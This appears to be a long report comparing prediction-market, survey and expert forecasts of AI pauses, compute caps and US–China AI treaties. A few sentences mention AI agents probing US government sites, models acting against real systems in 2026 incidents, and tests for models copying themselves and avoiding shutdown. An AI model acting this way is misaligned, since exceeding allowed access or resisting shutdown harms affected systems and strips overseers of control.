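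Forecasters' answers to a related question suggest that even the 40% may be too high. In Metaculus' *Human/Machine Intelligence Parity by 2040?*, 52 users put the chance of the same restrictions at 30% if AI matches human intelligence by 2040 and 15% if it doesn't, so a consistent forecaster's overall estimate must lie between 15% and 30%. But the 40% and the conditional forecasts probably come from different people, who may have answered at different times.

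Forecasters were much more sceptical about the near term. Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023) was about whether the US would, before 2026, limit how much compute individuals or companies may have. The forecast was 1% from 38 people in October 2024 and 0.1% from 80 people that December. Metaculus has since recorded the outcome as No, which is little evidence of who forecasts well, because forecasts of 1% and 0.1% would both look right.

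Manifold's *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, a copy of the Metaculus question, could have resolved Yes even if the limit had nothing to do with AI safety. Its background text mentions cryptography, cryptocurrency and the environment as other possible reasons for a limit.

In December 2025 Manifold also showed a 17% chance that any developed country would limit the compute used for AI training "by 2026", and a 1% chance that China would submit to voluntary caps by the end of 2025. The number of traders in each market is unknown. "By 2026" could mean by the start or the end of that year, so the 17% forecast may cover a few weeks or more than twelve months.

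Forecasts give only an upper limit on the chance of a compute cap between states. Metaculus users gave a US–China agreement limiting frontier AI a 9% chance before 2029. A joint compute cap would count as such an agreement, so their forecast implies at most a 9% chance of a US–China cap by then.

### Pauses by companies

Much of the interest in forecasting a pause began with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. It urged all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. According to Aldred, the letter collected over 25,000 signatures within five weeks.

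Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) covered voluntary pauses. It would resolve yes if at least one of the three companies announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. In January 2025 the median forecast from 81 people was 4%. The mean was 6.7%, so a few of them must have thought a pause much more likely. The forecast was 2.5% when 85 people had taken part.

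Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* had the same resolution criteria as the Metaculus question but showed a 12% chance, with 57 traders. The two figures may come from different months, but the gap is a reason not to compare figures from the two platforms directly. Both questions closed at the start of 2026. In January 2025, Manifold also showed a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause its AI capabilities research before 2027, with an unknown number of traders.

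The AI Pathways participants were more hopeful about companies acting together. They gave a 50% chance that three of the largest companies would jointly commit to constrain the development or deployment of AI capabilities before 2027. Metaculus users later put the chance of a similar statement before 2026 at only 10%. The earlier deadline can explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

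OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again after its agents probed US government sites. Anthropic described its own partial pause in a post on 31 August.

Traders had thought it unlikely that a major AI company would pause research. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* describes a real-money Kalshi contract that pays out if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses "any AI research training or development" for safety reasons before 2027, with The New York Times as the source for the outcome. The implied chance was 13% in June 2026. ClearMarket's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research before 2027* showed 10% in the same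 month, with $4 traded in a day and about $5,000 in total.

On an ordinary reading, OpenAI's August pause meets those terms. It would not have met the Metaculus terms even with a later deadline, because the company stopped one kind of training rather than all runs above a certain size. A forecaster who treated "a company pauses" as a single event could have been right about one question and badly wrong about the other.

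Manifold's question *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* was even easier to satisfy. It would resolve yes if a company worth more than $100 billion, or with annual revenue above $50 billion, delayed a product for safety reasons before 2027. The market's probability was 25% in May 2026, but only three people had traded.

In July, *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, published in Faster, Please!, suggested that prediction markets might offer a hint of a slowdown. The piece is a notable concession because its author had long doubted that governments would do much to delay AI. But a market with $4 of trading in a day is poor evidence of a slowdown.

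In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to the news agency ANI. Both expressed support for slower development, but the step Anthropic committed to on its own was to let in outside evaluators, which does not by itself slow development.

### A moratorium in one country

The 2023 letter also led to a Manifold market, *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training*, which had 80 traders and resolved No after its deadline of 1 January 2025. One trader put the chance at 15–20% in a comment, but the market price at the time is unknown.

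The market's rules used the word "moratorium" but did not require a halt. A law, executive order or federal regulation that required developers to get a permit for runs above a defined size would have counted, even if it exempted the military. The US government did not meet even this standard, which was much weaker than the one in the letter.

Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* recorded a 96.9% chance in April 2026, from a market with 222 traders, that an "AI data center moratorium" would pass before 2027. Such a moratorium would stop construction, and a local one could count if the market's rules allow it. Developers could keep training in existing data centres, so the 96.9% doesn't indicate how likely a national halt to training is. Neither does LEAP's 50% for a restriction on releases by 2030.

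### Pauses across several countries

In January 2025, Manifold showed a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect on 1 January 2028. A pause that began in 2026 and ended in 2027 would not count. The number of traders is unknown, and the estimate predates the incidents and summits of 2026.

Manifold's question *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has the most detailed terms. It resolves yes if, before 2034, governments halt the training of frontier AI beyond a defined threshold or impose compute or capability limits strict enough to prevent AGI. The limits must be binding or enforced, for example by inspections or chip controls. A ban on a narrow use, such as autonomous weapons, does not count.

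Under these terms, the market resolves Yes if the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all adopt the moratorium. It also resolves Yes if a smaller coalition adopts the moratorium and commits to enforcing it against everyone else, using sanctions or export controls, along with credible threats to escalate. A US-led coalition could therefore produce a Yes without China's agreement. The market stood at 23% in March 2026, with nine traders.

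Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* had more traders, 54, and a price of 24% in September 2025. It asks whether people will deliberately stop AI progress worldwide for 12 months by the end of 2030. The market's creator explained that the halt had to be global but the policies causing it did not. If the United States somehow stopped progress everywhere by itself, that would count, even if no other state had accepted a limit.

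AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* puts the chance of a "global AI pause" at 29%. The site takes its forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, and last updated them on 26 June 2026. The deadline is in January of a year between about 2033 and 2035, judging by the forecast's place in the list, though AI Digest warns against treating the timeline's months and years as definitive. The timeline doesn't show the full terms or the number of forecasters, so the 29% may come from a market as small as the one with nine traders.

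### Military limits

The Institute for Security and Technology and Metaculus published their study of AI and nuclear weapons in September 2022. They wanted to learn which confidence-building measures between nuclear powers might succeed, but this first study measured dangers and contains no forecast of an agreement.

Metaculus's professional forecasters estimated a 20% chance that the United States would make a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command systems by the start of 2028, with public evidence of this by 2038. They estimated a 15% chance for China. The study does not give the number of forecasters.

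The figure for China is lower because the forecasters thought the public was less likely to find out, even though they thought China was more likely to adopt the technology. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of adopting it and a 35% chance that this would become public, for a combined chance of 21%. The same forecaster's figures for China were 70% and 15%, for a combined chance of about 11%.

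The closest thing to a forecast about a diplomatic commitment was a 5% chance that by 2028 China would abandon its policy of "no first use", a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. China could drop this promise without consulting anyone, but forecasters expected it to last. The forecast doesn't cover whether two rivals would make a new promise.

Biden and Xi did make a new commitment two years later in Lima, where they affirmed human control of nuclear weapons after months of reported resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described followed in November 2026.

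Neither commitment rules out the events in the 2022 forecasts. The forecasters thought a neural network might first help to clean up noisy signals or plan a missile's path, with conventional systems checking its output. A president could still make every decision to launch, so both countries could keep the promise made in Lima.

The only available forecast for a treaty on military AI is AI Digest's 33% chance that an international treaty will limit autonomous AI weapons. The deadline appears to be January 2030, judging by the forecast's place in the timeline. The timeline doesn't specify which states must join or what the treaty must forbid, so a treaty among small states that own few such weapons might count.

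### Whether narrower limits get higher forecasts

A US–China treaty on transparency over large training runs can't be more probable than the general treaty in the Metaculus questions, because it would also count as a treaty that "monitors AI development". A ban on autonomous weapons could be more probable, since it would probably fall outside those questions.

The deadlines differ, so the last column of the table converts each forecast into a constant yearly chance.

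| Limit | Forecast | Date of forecast | Deadline | Forecasters or traders | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limiting autonomous weapons | 33% | June 2026 | About January 2030 | Unknown | 11% |
| US and China sign a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development | 26% | August 2025 | Start of 2030 | 26 | 7% |
| US and China are party to such a treaty | 17% | November 2025 | Start of 2030 | 22 in August 2025 | 4% |
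| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI | 9% | June 2026 | Start of 2029 | 144 | 4% |
| US and China sign a treaty on transparency over training runs | 16% | May 2023 | 2030 | 5 or 6 on average | 3% |
| Global AI pause | 29% | June 2026 | About 2033–2035 | Unknown | 4–5% |
| Enforced moratorium on frontier AI | 23% | March 2026 | End of 2033 | 9 | 3% |
| International pause in effect | 5% | January 2025 | 1 January 2028 | Unknown | 2% |

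The autonomous weapons treaty has the highest yearly chance, as the hypothesis predicts. Limits on training are no more likely per year than a general treaty, and most are less likely. For example, a signed transparency treaty is less than half as likely per year as a signed treaty of any kind on AI development. That fits the rule about added conditions, although different people made the two forecasts more than two years apart.

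The pause forecasts look high compared with the treaty forecasts. Nine Manifold traders gave a 23% chance of an enforced moratorium by the end of 2033, while Metaculus users gave a 26% chance of the United States and China being party to any treaty on AI development in 2035. Someone who held both views would have to think that most successful treaties would be moratoriums, or that a coalition might well impose a moratorium on China. A simpler explanation, consistent with the moratorium market's only comment ("I hope so..."), is that a small play-money market attracts people who want a pause.

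The high forecast for an autonomous weapons treaty might also have little to do with its subject, because a treaty that doesn't need both the United States and China is easier to conclude, whatever it covers. Metaculus users gave a 35% chance that a new AI safety organisation would be established before 2029, or about 16% a year. That organisation would need only three G7 members and could have a very broad remit, yet its yearly chance is higher than that of the weapons treaty. No two of these questions have the same states, deadline and legal form but different subjects, so the forecasts can't show how much the subject matters.

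The diplomatic record gives the hypothesis some support, since American and Chinese leaders have apparently agreed twice on human control of military decisions but have not agreed on a cap on training compute. Neither occasion produced a treaty, so a forecasting question that required one would have resolved No both times.

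## How the groups' answers compare

LEAP's experts and superforecasters are the only two groups known to have answered the same question about governments limiting AI, and their median forecasts were identical. Policy practitioners and platform forecasters answered different questions, so it is unclear whether the practitioners are more pessimistic. AI governance researchers have given no group forecast to compare with the others.

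### The main results side by side

Only seven of the 13 results in the table are probabilities.

| Group | Event | States involved | Deadline | Date asked | Respondents | Type of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-policy experts, Brandt and Segal | Common, enforced AI rules instead of rival national ones | All major countries | 2035 | April–June 2026 | 362 | Coherence score, 0–100 | Median 29 |
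| Foreign-policy experts, Council on Foreign Relations | Binding treaty on frontier AI in force, with verification or enforcement | Several, unnamed | 2035 | April–June 2026 | About 240 | Likelihood score | Not in the text of CFR's articles |
| Strategists, Atlantic Council | Technology governance brings the greatest rise in cooperation | Unnamed | 2036 | November–December 2025 | 447 | Share choosing it | 20% |
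| National-security practitioners, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The US pursues arms control for AI-enabled weapons | US and unnamed others | None | April–July 2026 | 111 | Support | 61% |
| European AI policy experts, Ojanen and colleagues | Treaties or international bodies establish robust global governance | Unnamed | End of the decade | 2024 | 22 | Likelihood score | 27% likely or very likely |
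| AGI safety and governance experts, Schuett and colleagues | Companies pause after finding dangerous capabilities | None | None | April–May 2023 | 51 | Support | Mean 1.6 on a scale from −2 to 2 |
| LEAP experts | A government restricts a model's initial release | US, UK or EU, acting alone | 2030 | May–June 2026 | Unknown | Probability | 50% |
| LEAP superforecasters | A government restricts a model's initial release | US, UK or EU, acting alone | 2030 | May–June 2026 | Unknown | Probability | 50% |
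| Metaculus users | Both are party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development | US and China | Start of 2030 | November 2025 | 22 in August 2025 | Probability | 17% |
| Metaculus users | Agreement to limit frontier AI | US and China | Start of 2029 | June 2026 | 144 | Probability | 9% |
| AI Pathways participants | Both sign a treaty on transparency over training runs | US and China | 2030 | May 2023 | 5 or 6 on average | Probability | 16% |
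| Manifold traders | Enforced moratorium on frontier AI | A coalition, with or without China | End of 2033 | March 2026 | 9 | Probability | 23% |
| Users of AI Digest's source platforms | Treaty limiting autonomous weapons | Unnamed | About January 2030 | June 2026 | Unknown | Probability | 33% |

### Which results can be compared

Two groups can be compared fairly only if they gave the same type of answer, about the same event, with the same deadline, at roughly the same time. Of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 results, only one meets all four conditions.

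Keeping only the pairs in which both answers are of the same type leaves 23. Of these, 21 pair probabilities, one pairs likelihood scores and one pairs measures of support. This requirement alone rules out any direct comparison between the platforms and the foreign-policy experts, practitioners or governance researchers, because none of those three groups has a published probability of a limit.

Only the two LEAP results concern the same event. The likelihood scores come from CFR's question about a treaty and the European panel's much looser question. Of the two measures of support, one covers arms control between states and the other covers pauses by companies.

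LEAP's experts and superforecasters also had the same deadline and answered in the same few weeks, so their forecasts pass the remaining tests.

LEAP's 50% is for an event that any one of three governments could bring about alone, while the 9% from Metaculus users is for an agreement between two rivals, the US and China. The gap therefore doesn't show that LEAP's experts are more hopeful about international limits, even though both probabilities are from mid-2026 and their deadlines are about a year apart.

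Similar numbers can mislead too. The AI Pathways participants gave a transparency treaty a 16% chance, almost the same as the 17% forecast on Metaculus for a broader treaty. But signing a treaty is easier than becoming party to one, and the forecasts are two and a half years apart. Metaculus brought both professional forecasters and subject specialists to the workshop, so the 16% doesn't represent either group alone.

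### Experts and superforecasters

Experts and superforecasters seem to give similar answers to the same question. Their medians for a release restriction by 2030 were equal, and they were close on related questions in the same wave. For a major AI-caused harm event by 2050, the superforecasters' median was eight percentage points higher than the experts'. If such an event happens, both groups gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

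In LEAP's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues also found that the two groups mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. Their medians for a US–China treaty would probably be close as well, though the gap might be larger because a treaty question is closer to superforecasters' known strengths than a question about AI capabilities. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence community.

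### Practitioners and platform forecasters

The same person could hold the typical views of both CFR's experts and Metaculus users, even though CFR's experts sound gloomier. Suppose she gives a 26% chance to the United States and China being party to an AI treaty in 2035, as Metaculus users did in November 2025. She expects a coherence score of 50 if the treaty exists, because it might only monitor development and other states might stay out, and 22 if it doesn't. Weighted by those chances, her expected score is 29, which is CFR's median.

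The practitioners' answers are even harder to turn into a forecast. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, only 10% opposed arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 17% were uncertain. Fourteen people chose "other", and most gave conditional support. Some doubted that anyone could design or enforce such agreements, and others wanted non-binding norms first.

Practitioners also rated international coordination as the least effective way to reduce catastrophic AI risks. 44% had confidence in it, while about three-quarters had confidence in testing and evaluating models. They were rating how well coordination would work, not how likely it is.

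The strategists' answers have a similar problem. According to the Atlantic Council, one in five expected technology governance to bring the greatest rise in international cooperation, slightly more than the 19% who chose climate change. But they were ranking areas of cooperation, so someone who expected very little cooperation anywhere could still have chosen technology. In the same survey, 71% expected the United Nations to lose influence over the decade, and 6% expected it to gain influence.

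A direct comparison would have been easy to arrange. Two of Tkeshelashvili's three co-authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, and their survey was open throughout LEAP's ninth wave. If both surveys had included the question about release restrictions, readers could compare practitioners' forecasts with those of superforecasters.

The answers CFR collected to its treaty question may help show whether its respondents are more pessimistic than the platform users. If most chose "likely", it would be hard to call them more pessimistic. A majority for "unlikely" would be only weak evidence that they are, since many people would use that word for a 17% or 26% chance.

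### Governance researchers

There is very little evidence about the probabilities that governance researchers would give. The European panel's answers are the closest available, but the panel mixed researchers with practitioners, and its likelihood scores can't be converted into probabilities.

LEAP provides only limited, indirect evidence of what governance researchers expect of international limits. Its policy group includes some governance researchers, and the panel's expert professions differed little in their forecasts of AI progress. Governance researchers might therefore also give a release restriction about a 50% chance by 2030, if they resemble the rest of the policy group and if professions agree about governments as much as they do about technology. Even then, the forecast would be about one government acting alone.

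### Disagreement within groups

On LEAP's early questions, experts disagreed with one another far more than they disagreed with superforecasters as a group. In the second wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster were 20 percentage points apart on the share of sales of recently approved drugs that would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. But a quarter of experts expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%, a gap of more than 40 points.

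Murphy and colleagues separated this kind of disagreement from each expert's uncertainty about her own forecast. For many quantities, LEAP asks for low, middle and high forecasts. Respondents should see a 25% chance that the outcome will fall below their low forecast and a 25% chance that it will exceed their high one. For the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030, the median expert gave a middle forecast of 18% and a low forecast of 9%. The gap between an expert's low and high forecasts shows her own uncertainty, and the spread of middle forecasts across experts shows their disagreement.

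Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation was within individual forecasters and 51% was between them. The standard formula for dividing variation in this way is:

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between forecasters' averages

Suppose one expert thinks AI-discovered drugs are equally likely to have 10% or 30% of sales, and another thinks 30% and 50% are equally likely. Their averages are 20% and 40%. Each expert's possible outcomes lie 10 points from her average, so the variance within forecasters is 10², or 100. Each average also lies 10 points from the overall average of 30%, so the variance between forecasters is 100 too. The total variance of 200 is therefore split evenly between the two sources. LEAP found an almost even split.

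The 51% describes disagreement between individuals, not between professions. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, so an expert's profession is of little use in predicting her forecast. The gap between experts and the public is larger, but their answers still overlap heavily. On questions with a clear link to AI progress, a randomly chosen expert was 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. If chance means half the time, the expert gave the faster forecast in about 58 of 100 such pairs.

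Professions might disagree more about treaties. But a five-point gap between two groups' treaty forecasts might not be due to their jobs if people within each group differ by much more than that.

### What a median can hide

The practitioners' median probability of AI operating outside human control within ten years was 33%. Their answers clustered at both ends of the range, so relatively few of them held a view close to the median.

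The answers to LEAP's release question could be split in the same way without the medians showing it. The median expert's dates of 2028, 2030 and 2034 describe a typical expert's uncertainty, not the range of opinion among experts. Two invented panels of five people show the difference. Each member names the years by which they see a 25%, 50% and 75% chance.

| Panel | Members | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
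|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | All five | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Split | Two | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Split | One | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Split | Two | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 |

Both panels have medians of 2028, 2030 and 2034, but in the split panel two people think a restriction is close and two expect to wait decades. Readers can't tell from the published medians which panel LEAP's experts resemble. They would need the range covering the middle half of the experts' answers for a single probability, such as the years they named for a 50% chance.

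The superforecasters' median was also 50% by 2030, but the two groups could still hold very different opinions. For example, the medians could match even if the experts were split and the superforecasters largely agreed with each other.

### Who is missing

Chinese officials and researchers are the most important people missing from these results. CFR and the Atlantic Council each had only about seven respondents from East Asia and nearby regions. The Atlantic Council's seven were two citizens each of Japan and Taiwan and one each of China, Indonesia and Singapore. None of the results in the table gives a separate figure for Chinese respondents.

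The Millennium Project included AGI leaders from China but didn't ask them how likely an agreement was. The 22 Metaculus users who forecast the chance of a US–China treaty could live anywhere.

Other regions are almost as poorly represented. In the CFR survey, Brandt and Segal report shares below 1%, or no more than two people each, for Latin America and the Caribbean, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. They point out that the US–China deal their respondents favoured as a route to binding rules "would leave most of the world on the sidelines". Because the survey included so few people from these regions, it provides little evidence about whether other states would join such a deal.

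Answers can depend on where respondents come from. In the Atlantic Council's survey, people from the Global South rated China's future power higher than people from other regions did. This doesn't show whether they would also think a treaty is more likely. Someone who expects a stronger China might think a treaty is more likely because the United States will have to bargain, or less likely because China will see no reason to.

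The missing Chinese answers matter most for forecasts of a US–China agreement, because an agreement depends partly on Beijing's decision, which most respondents know only from outside. Suppose a US expert sees a 20% chance that Washington will accept a compute cap and guesses there is a 50% chance that Beijing would accept it if Washington did. Her forecast for an agreement is 10%. If a well-informed Chinese researcher could show her that the chance of Beijing accepting was 10%, her forecast would fall to 2%, while a 90% chance would raise it to 18%.

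Adding a few Chinese experts to an existing panel would not fix this. If 20 joined a panel of 230 and all gave higher forecasts than everyone else, the median would move up by only ten places in the original ranking of forecasts. Organisers would need to recruit many more Chinese respondents before they could report the group's answers separately, and would need to convince them that their answers would stay anonymous. Serving officials might still repeat their government's position, so researchers who advise them could be a better source.

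## Assumptions behind high and low estimates

A forecaster who gives a US–China limit on AI an 18% chance and one who gives it 3% may disagree only moderately about each step needed to reach one. The first may expect more alarm about AI, think alarmed governments are more willing to accept a limit, and trust inspections a little more.

People gave higher chances of US limits on computing power if they assumed faster AI progress or an AI disaster, and a lower chance of a US–China treaty if they assumed a fight over TikTok. Verification and the record of past treaties probably affect forecasts too, but no known treaty forecast shows how much. Experts and superforecasters disagree about the pace of AI, but neither group consistently expects faster progress, so this disagreement can't explain a lasting gap between their forecasts.

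### Three factors in a forecast

Suppose two people estimate the chance of a binding US–China limit on AI by the end of 2035. Each multiplies three probabilities. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Factor | High estimate | Low estimate | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm about AI becomes strong enough | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 38.7% |
| The US and China are then both willing | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 38.7% |
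| They then conclude terms they can verify | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 22.6% |
| Binding limit | 18% | 3% | 6 | 100% |

The ratios multiply to six (2 × 2 × 1.5), so the last column uses logarithms to divide the gap among them. Alarm, for example, accounts for log 2 / log 6, or 38.7%, of the gap.

Percentage points would give a less stable answer. If the low forecaster changes her mind only about alarm, her forecast rises three points, from 3% to 6%. If she has already adopted the other forecaster's views on willingness and verification, the same change raises her forecast nine points, from 9% to 18%.

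The second and third factors are probabilities given that the earlier steps have happened. A forecaster who thinks there is a 5% chance that the two governments are willing today should not put 0.05 in the second row, because today's reluctance is partly due to a lack of alarm. Using 0.05 would count that lack of alarm twice and cut the low estimate from 3% to 0.6%.

The calculation also leaves out agreements that don't depend on alarm. For instance, China might accept a limit in return for access to chips. If both forecasters added 2 percentage points for such agreements, their totals would be 20% and 5%, and the higher estimate would be four times the lower one instead of six times.

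### The reasons forecasters have published

Few forecasters have publicly explained their treaty estimates. On Metaculus, the treaty question had 22 forecasters and three comments by August 2025, and the question about a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 had 144 forecasters and five comments in June 2026. The published LEAP rationales closest to this subject are about AI harms and national restrictions on releases.

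Conditional forecasts offer another way to see which assumptions matter. Three pairs cover limits on AI or a treaty.

| Assumption | Outcome | If true | If false | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 | The US restricts computing capacity before 2050 | 30% | 15% | 52 Metaculus users |
| A "moderate AI catastrophe" happens first | The US restricts computing capacity by 2025 | 30% | 10% | 5 or 6 workshop participants on average |
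| The US bans TikTok or forces its sale | The US and China conclude an AI treaty | 1% | 5% | 11 Metaculus users |

Only the TikTok forecasts are about a treaty. The other two pairs concern one government, but they give some evidence about the first factor, because a government must be fairly alarmed to restrict its own companies.

An assumption can matter to everyone's forecast without explaining why two groups disagree. If experts and superforecasters both thought that faster AI progress doubled the chance of a treaty, and they agreed on how fast AI would improve, those views would not explain any of the gap between their forecasts.

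### The pace of AI

Faster AI progress could raise the forecast probability of a treaty by frightening governments sooner. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he warns that racing developers cut corners on safety. He calls for common standards and verification, but the chapter's summary gives no probability that governments will agree to them.

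Faster progress would also leave less time to negotiate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's ninth wave, optimists and pessimists about catastrophe agreed that rapid progress gives policy and society less time to adapt. The lost time can cancel out the effect of greater alarm. If faster AI raised the low forecaster's probability of sufficient alarm from 0.3 to 0.5 but cut her probability of verifiable terms from 0.4 to 0.24, her forecast would still be 3%.

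Experts expected faster AI progress than superforecasters did in a 2025 pilot study reported by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed. That would mean AI improving as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

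The study measured improvement in "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model is trained with twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The median expert gave the acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

Most of this gap came from different expectations about what AI would soon be able to do. When both groups assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%.

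In LEAP's eighth wave, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100. Assuming it happened, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

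Superforecasters also expected AI to complete longer tasks sooner than experts or the public did. They gave a 50% chance that by 2028 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert's date was 2030, and the public's was 2037.

Differences in how fast experts and superforecasters expect AI to progress can't explain the gap between their treaty forecasts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in the 2025 study and slightly slower progress in the 2026 one, but the gap in treaty forecasts stayed the same. The reversal in expected pace may have more to do with who counted as an expert than with any change of mind, since METR's eight were specialists in AI or in forecasting it, while LEAP's panel includes economists and think-tank staff. In either case, expert status is a poor guide to how soon a forecaster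 expects powerful AI.

Different expectations about the pace of AI progress could still explain why individuals disagree about the chance of a treaty. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and individual experts may differ from one another just as widely. Nobody has reported whether people who expect AGI sooner also think a treaty is more likely.

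### How dangerous AI looks

The experts and superforecasters in METR's study disagreed much more about what fast AI progress would do to society. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including world energy use halving or doubling in a single year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained when they assumed that AI progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold. Superforecasters cited physical barriers and human intervention, so some of them may rate the danger lower because they expect a stronger response.

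The Forecasting Research Institute studied the same kind of dispute in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

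At the start, the concerned group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap. Nor can disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive, since both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 (90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They disagreed about what would follow. The median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

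The participants also looked for questions that would settle their dispute by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Sceptics said real demonstrations would move them more than theory. The incidents of July and August 2026, in which models acted against real systems, are closer to a demonstration than anything available in 2023, but it is unclear whether they would satisfy the METR question.

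The concerned group might give lower treaty forecasts than the other group, because the two disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI, and a treaty is one possible response. A forecaster's high estimate of catastrophe can come partly from thinking a treaty is unlikely. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% without an international limit and 5% with one. If she gives the limit a 25% chance, her overall forecast of catastrophe is 20%. If she gives it a 75% chance, her overall forecast is 10%.

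Smaller disasters may matter more to governments, and superforecasters consider those at least as likely as experts do. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050, and its superforecasters gave 70%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. An event counted if it caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035, so their medians imply a chance of roughly 31% by then for experts and 35% for superforecasters. Anyone who shares those views and thinks only a disaster of this size could produce a treaty would put the chance of a treaty by 2035 below about a third. That limit is nearly the same for both groups, so they have little reason to disagree about the chance of a treaty because of this kind of danger.

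Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to trigger protective mandates before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, which is an argument for a high estimate. But 34 Metaculus users put the chance of an insufficient policy response at 78% if AI kills more than a million people before 2050. An insufficient response could still include a treaty, though these users don't seem to expect even enormous harm to lead reliably to strong action.

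Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they fear losing control of AI, but they argue that mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability could bring in other supporters. This wider range of concerns makes sufficient alarm about AI more likely, though people worried about jobs may demand retraining or tariffs rather than a cap on computing power.

The workshop's estimates of 30% and 10% link danger to forecasts of national limits. A link between danger and treaty forecasts is only plausible. Foreign-policy experts expected an accident to make AI governance more coherent, but they did not estimate the chance of a treaty after such an accident.

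### Rivalry between the United States and China

Rivalry mainly affects whether both governments would be willing to accept limits. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) describes research suggesting that they could face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each acts in its own interest and both end up worse off.

Suppose each of two governments values racing alone at 4, joint restraint at 3, a race between them at 2 and holding back alone at 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 from joint restraint.

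Inspections can change the result. Suppose a country that cheats gets 4 if it goes undetected, and 2 if inspectors catch it and the race resumes. If the chance of detection is q, cheating is worth 4 − 2q on average. When q is above one half, that is less than the 3 the country would get by complying. If undetected cheating were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would need to catch more than seven cheats in eight to make complying the better choice. A forecaster who thinks the winner of an AI race would dominate the world should therefore expect a harder negotiation than one who thinks the lead would be brief.

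In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on the MIRI treaty draft, Aaron Scher argues that winning the race to superintelligence may bring no benefit, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else. If leaders believed this, they might prefer joint restraint to racing alone, and they would have little reason to cheat even without inspectors. His argument supports a high estimate only if both governments come to believe it.

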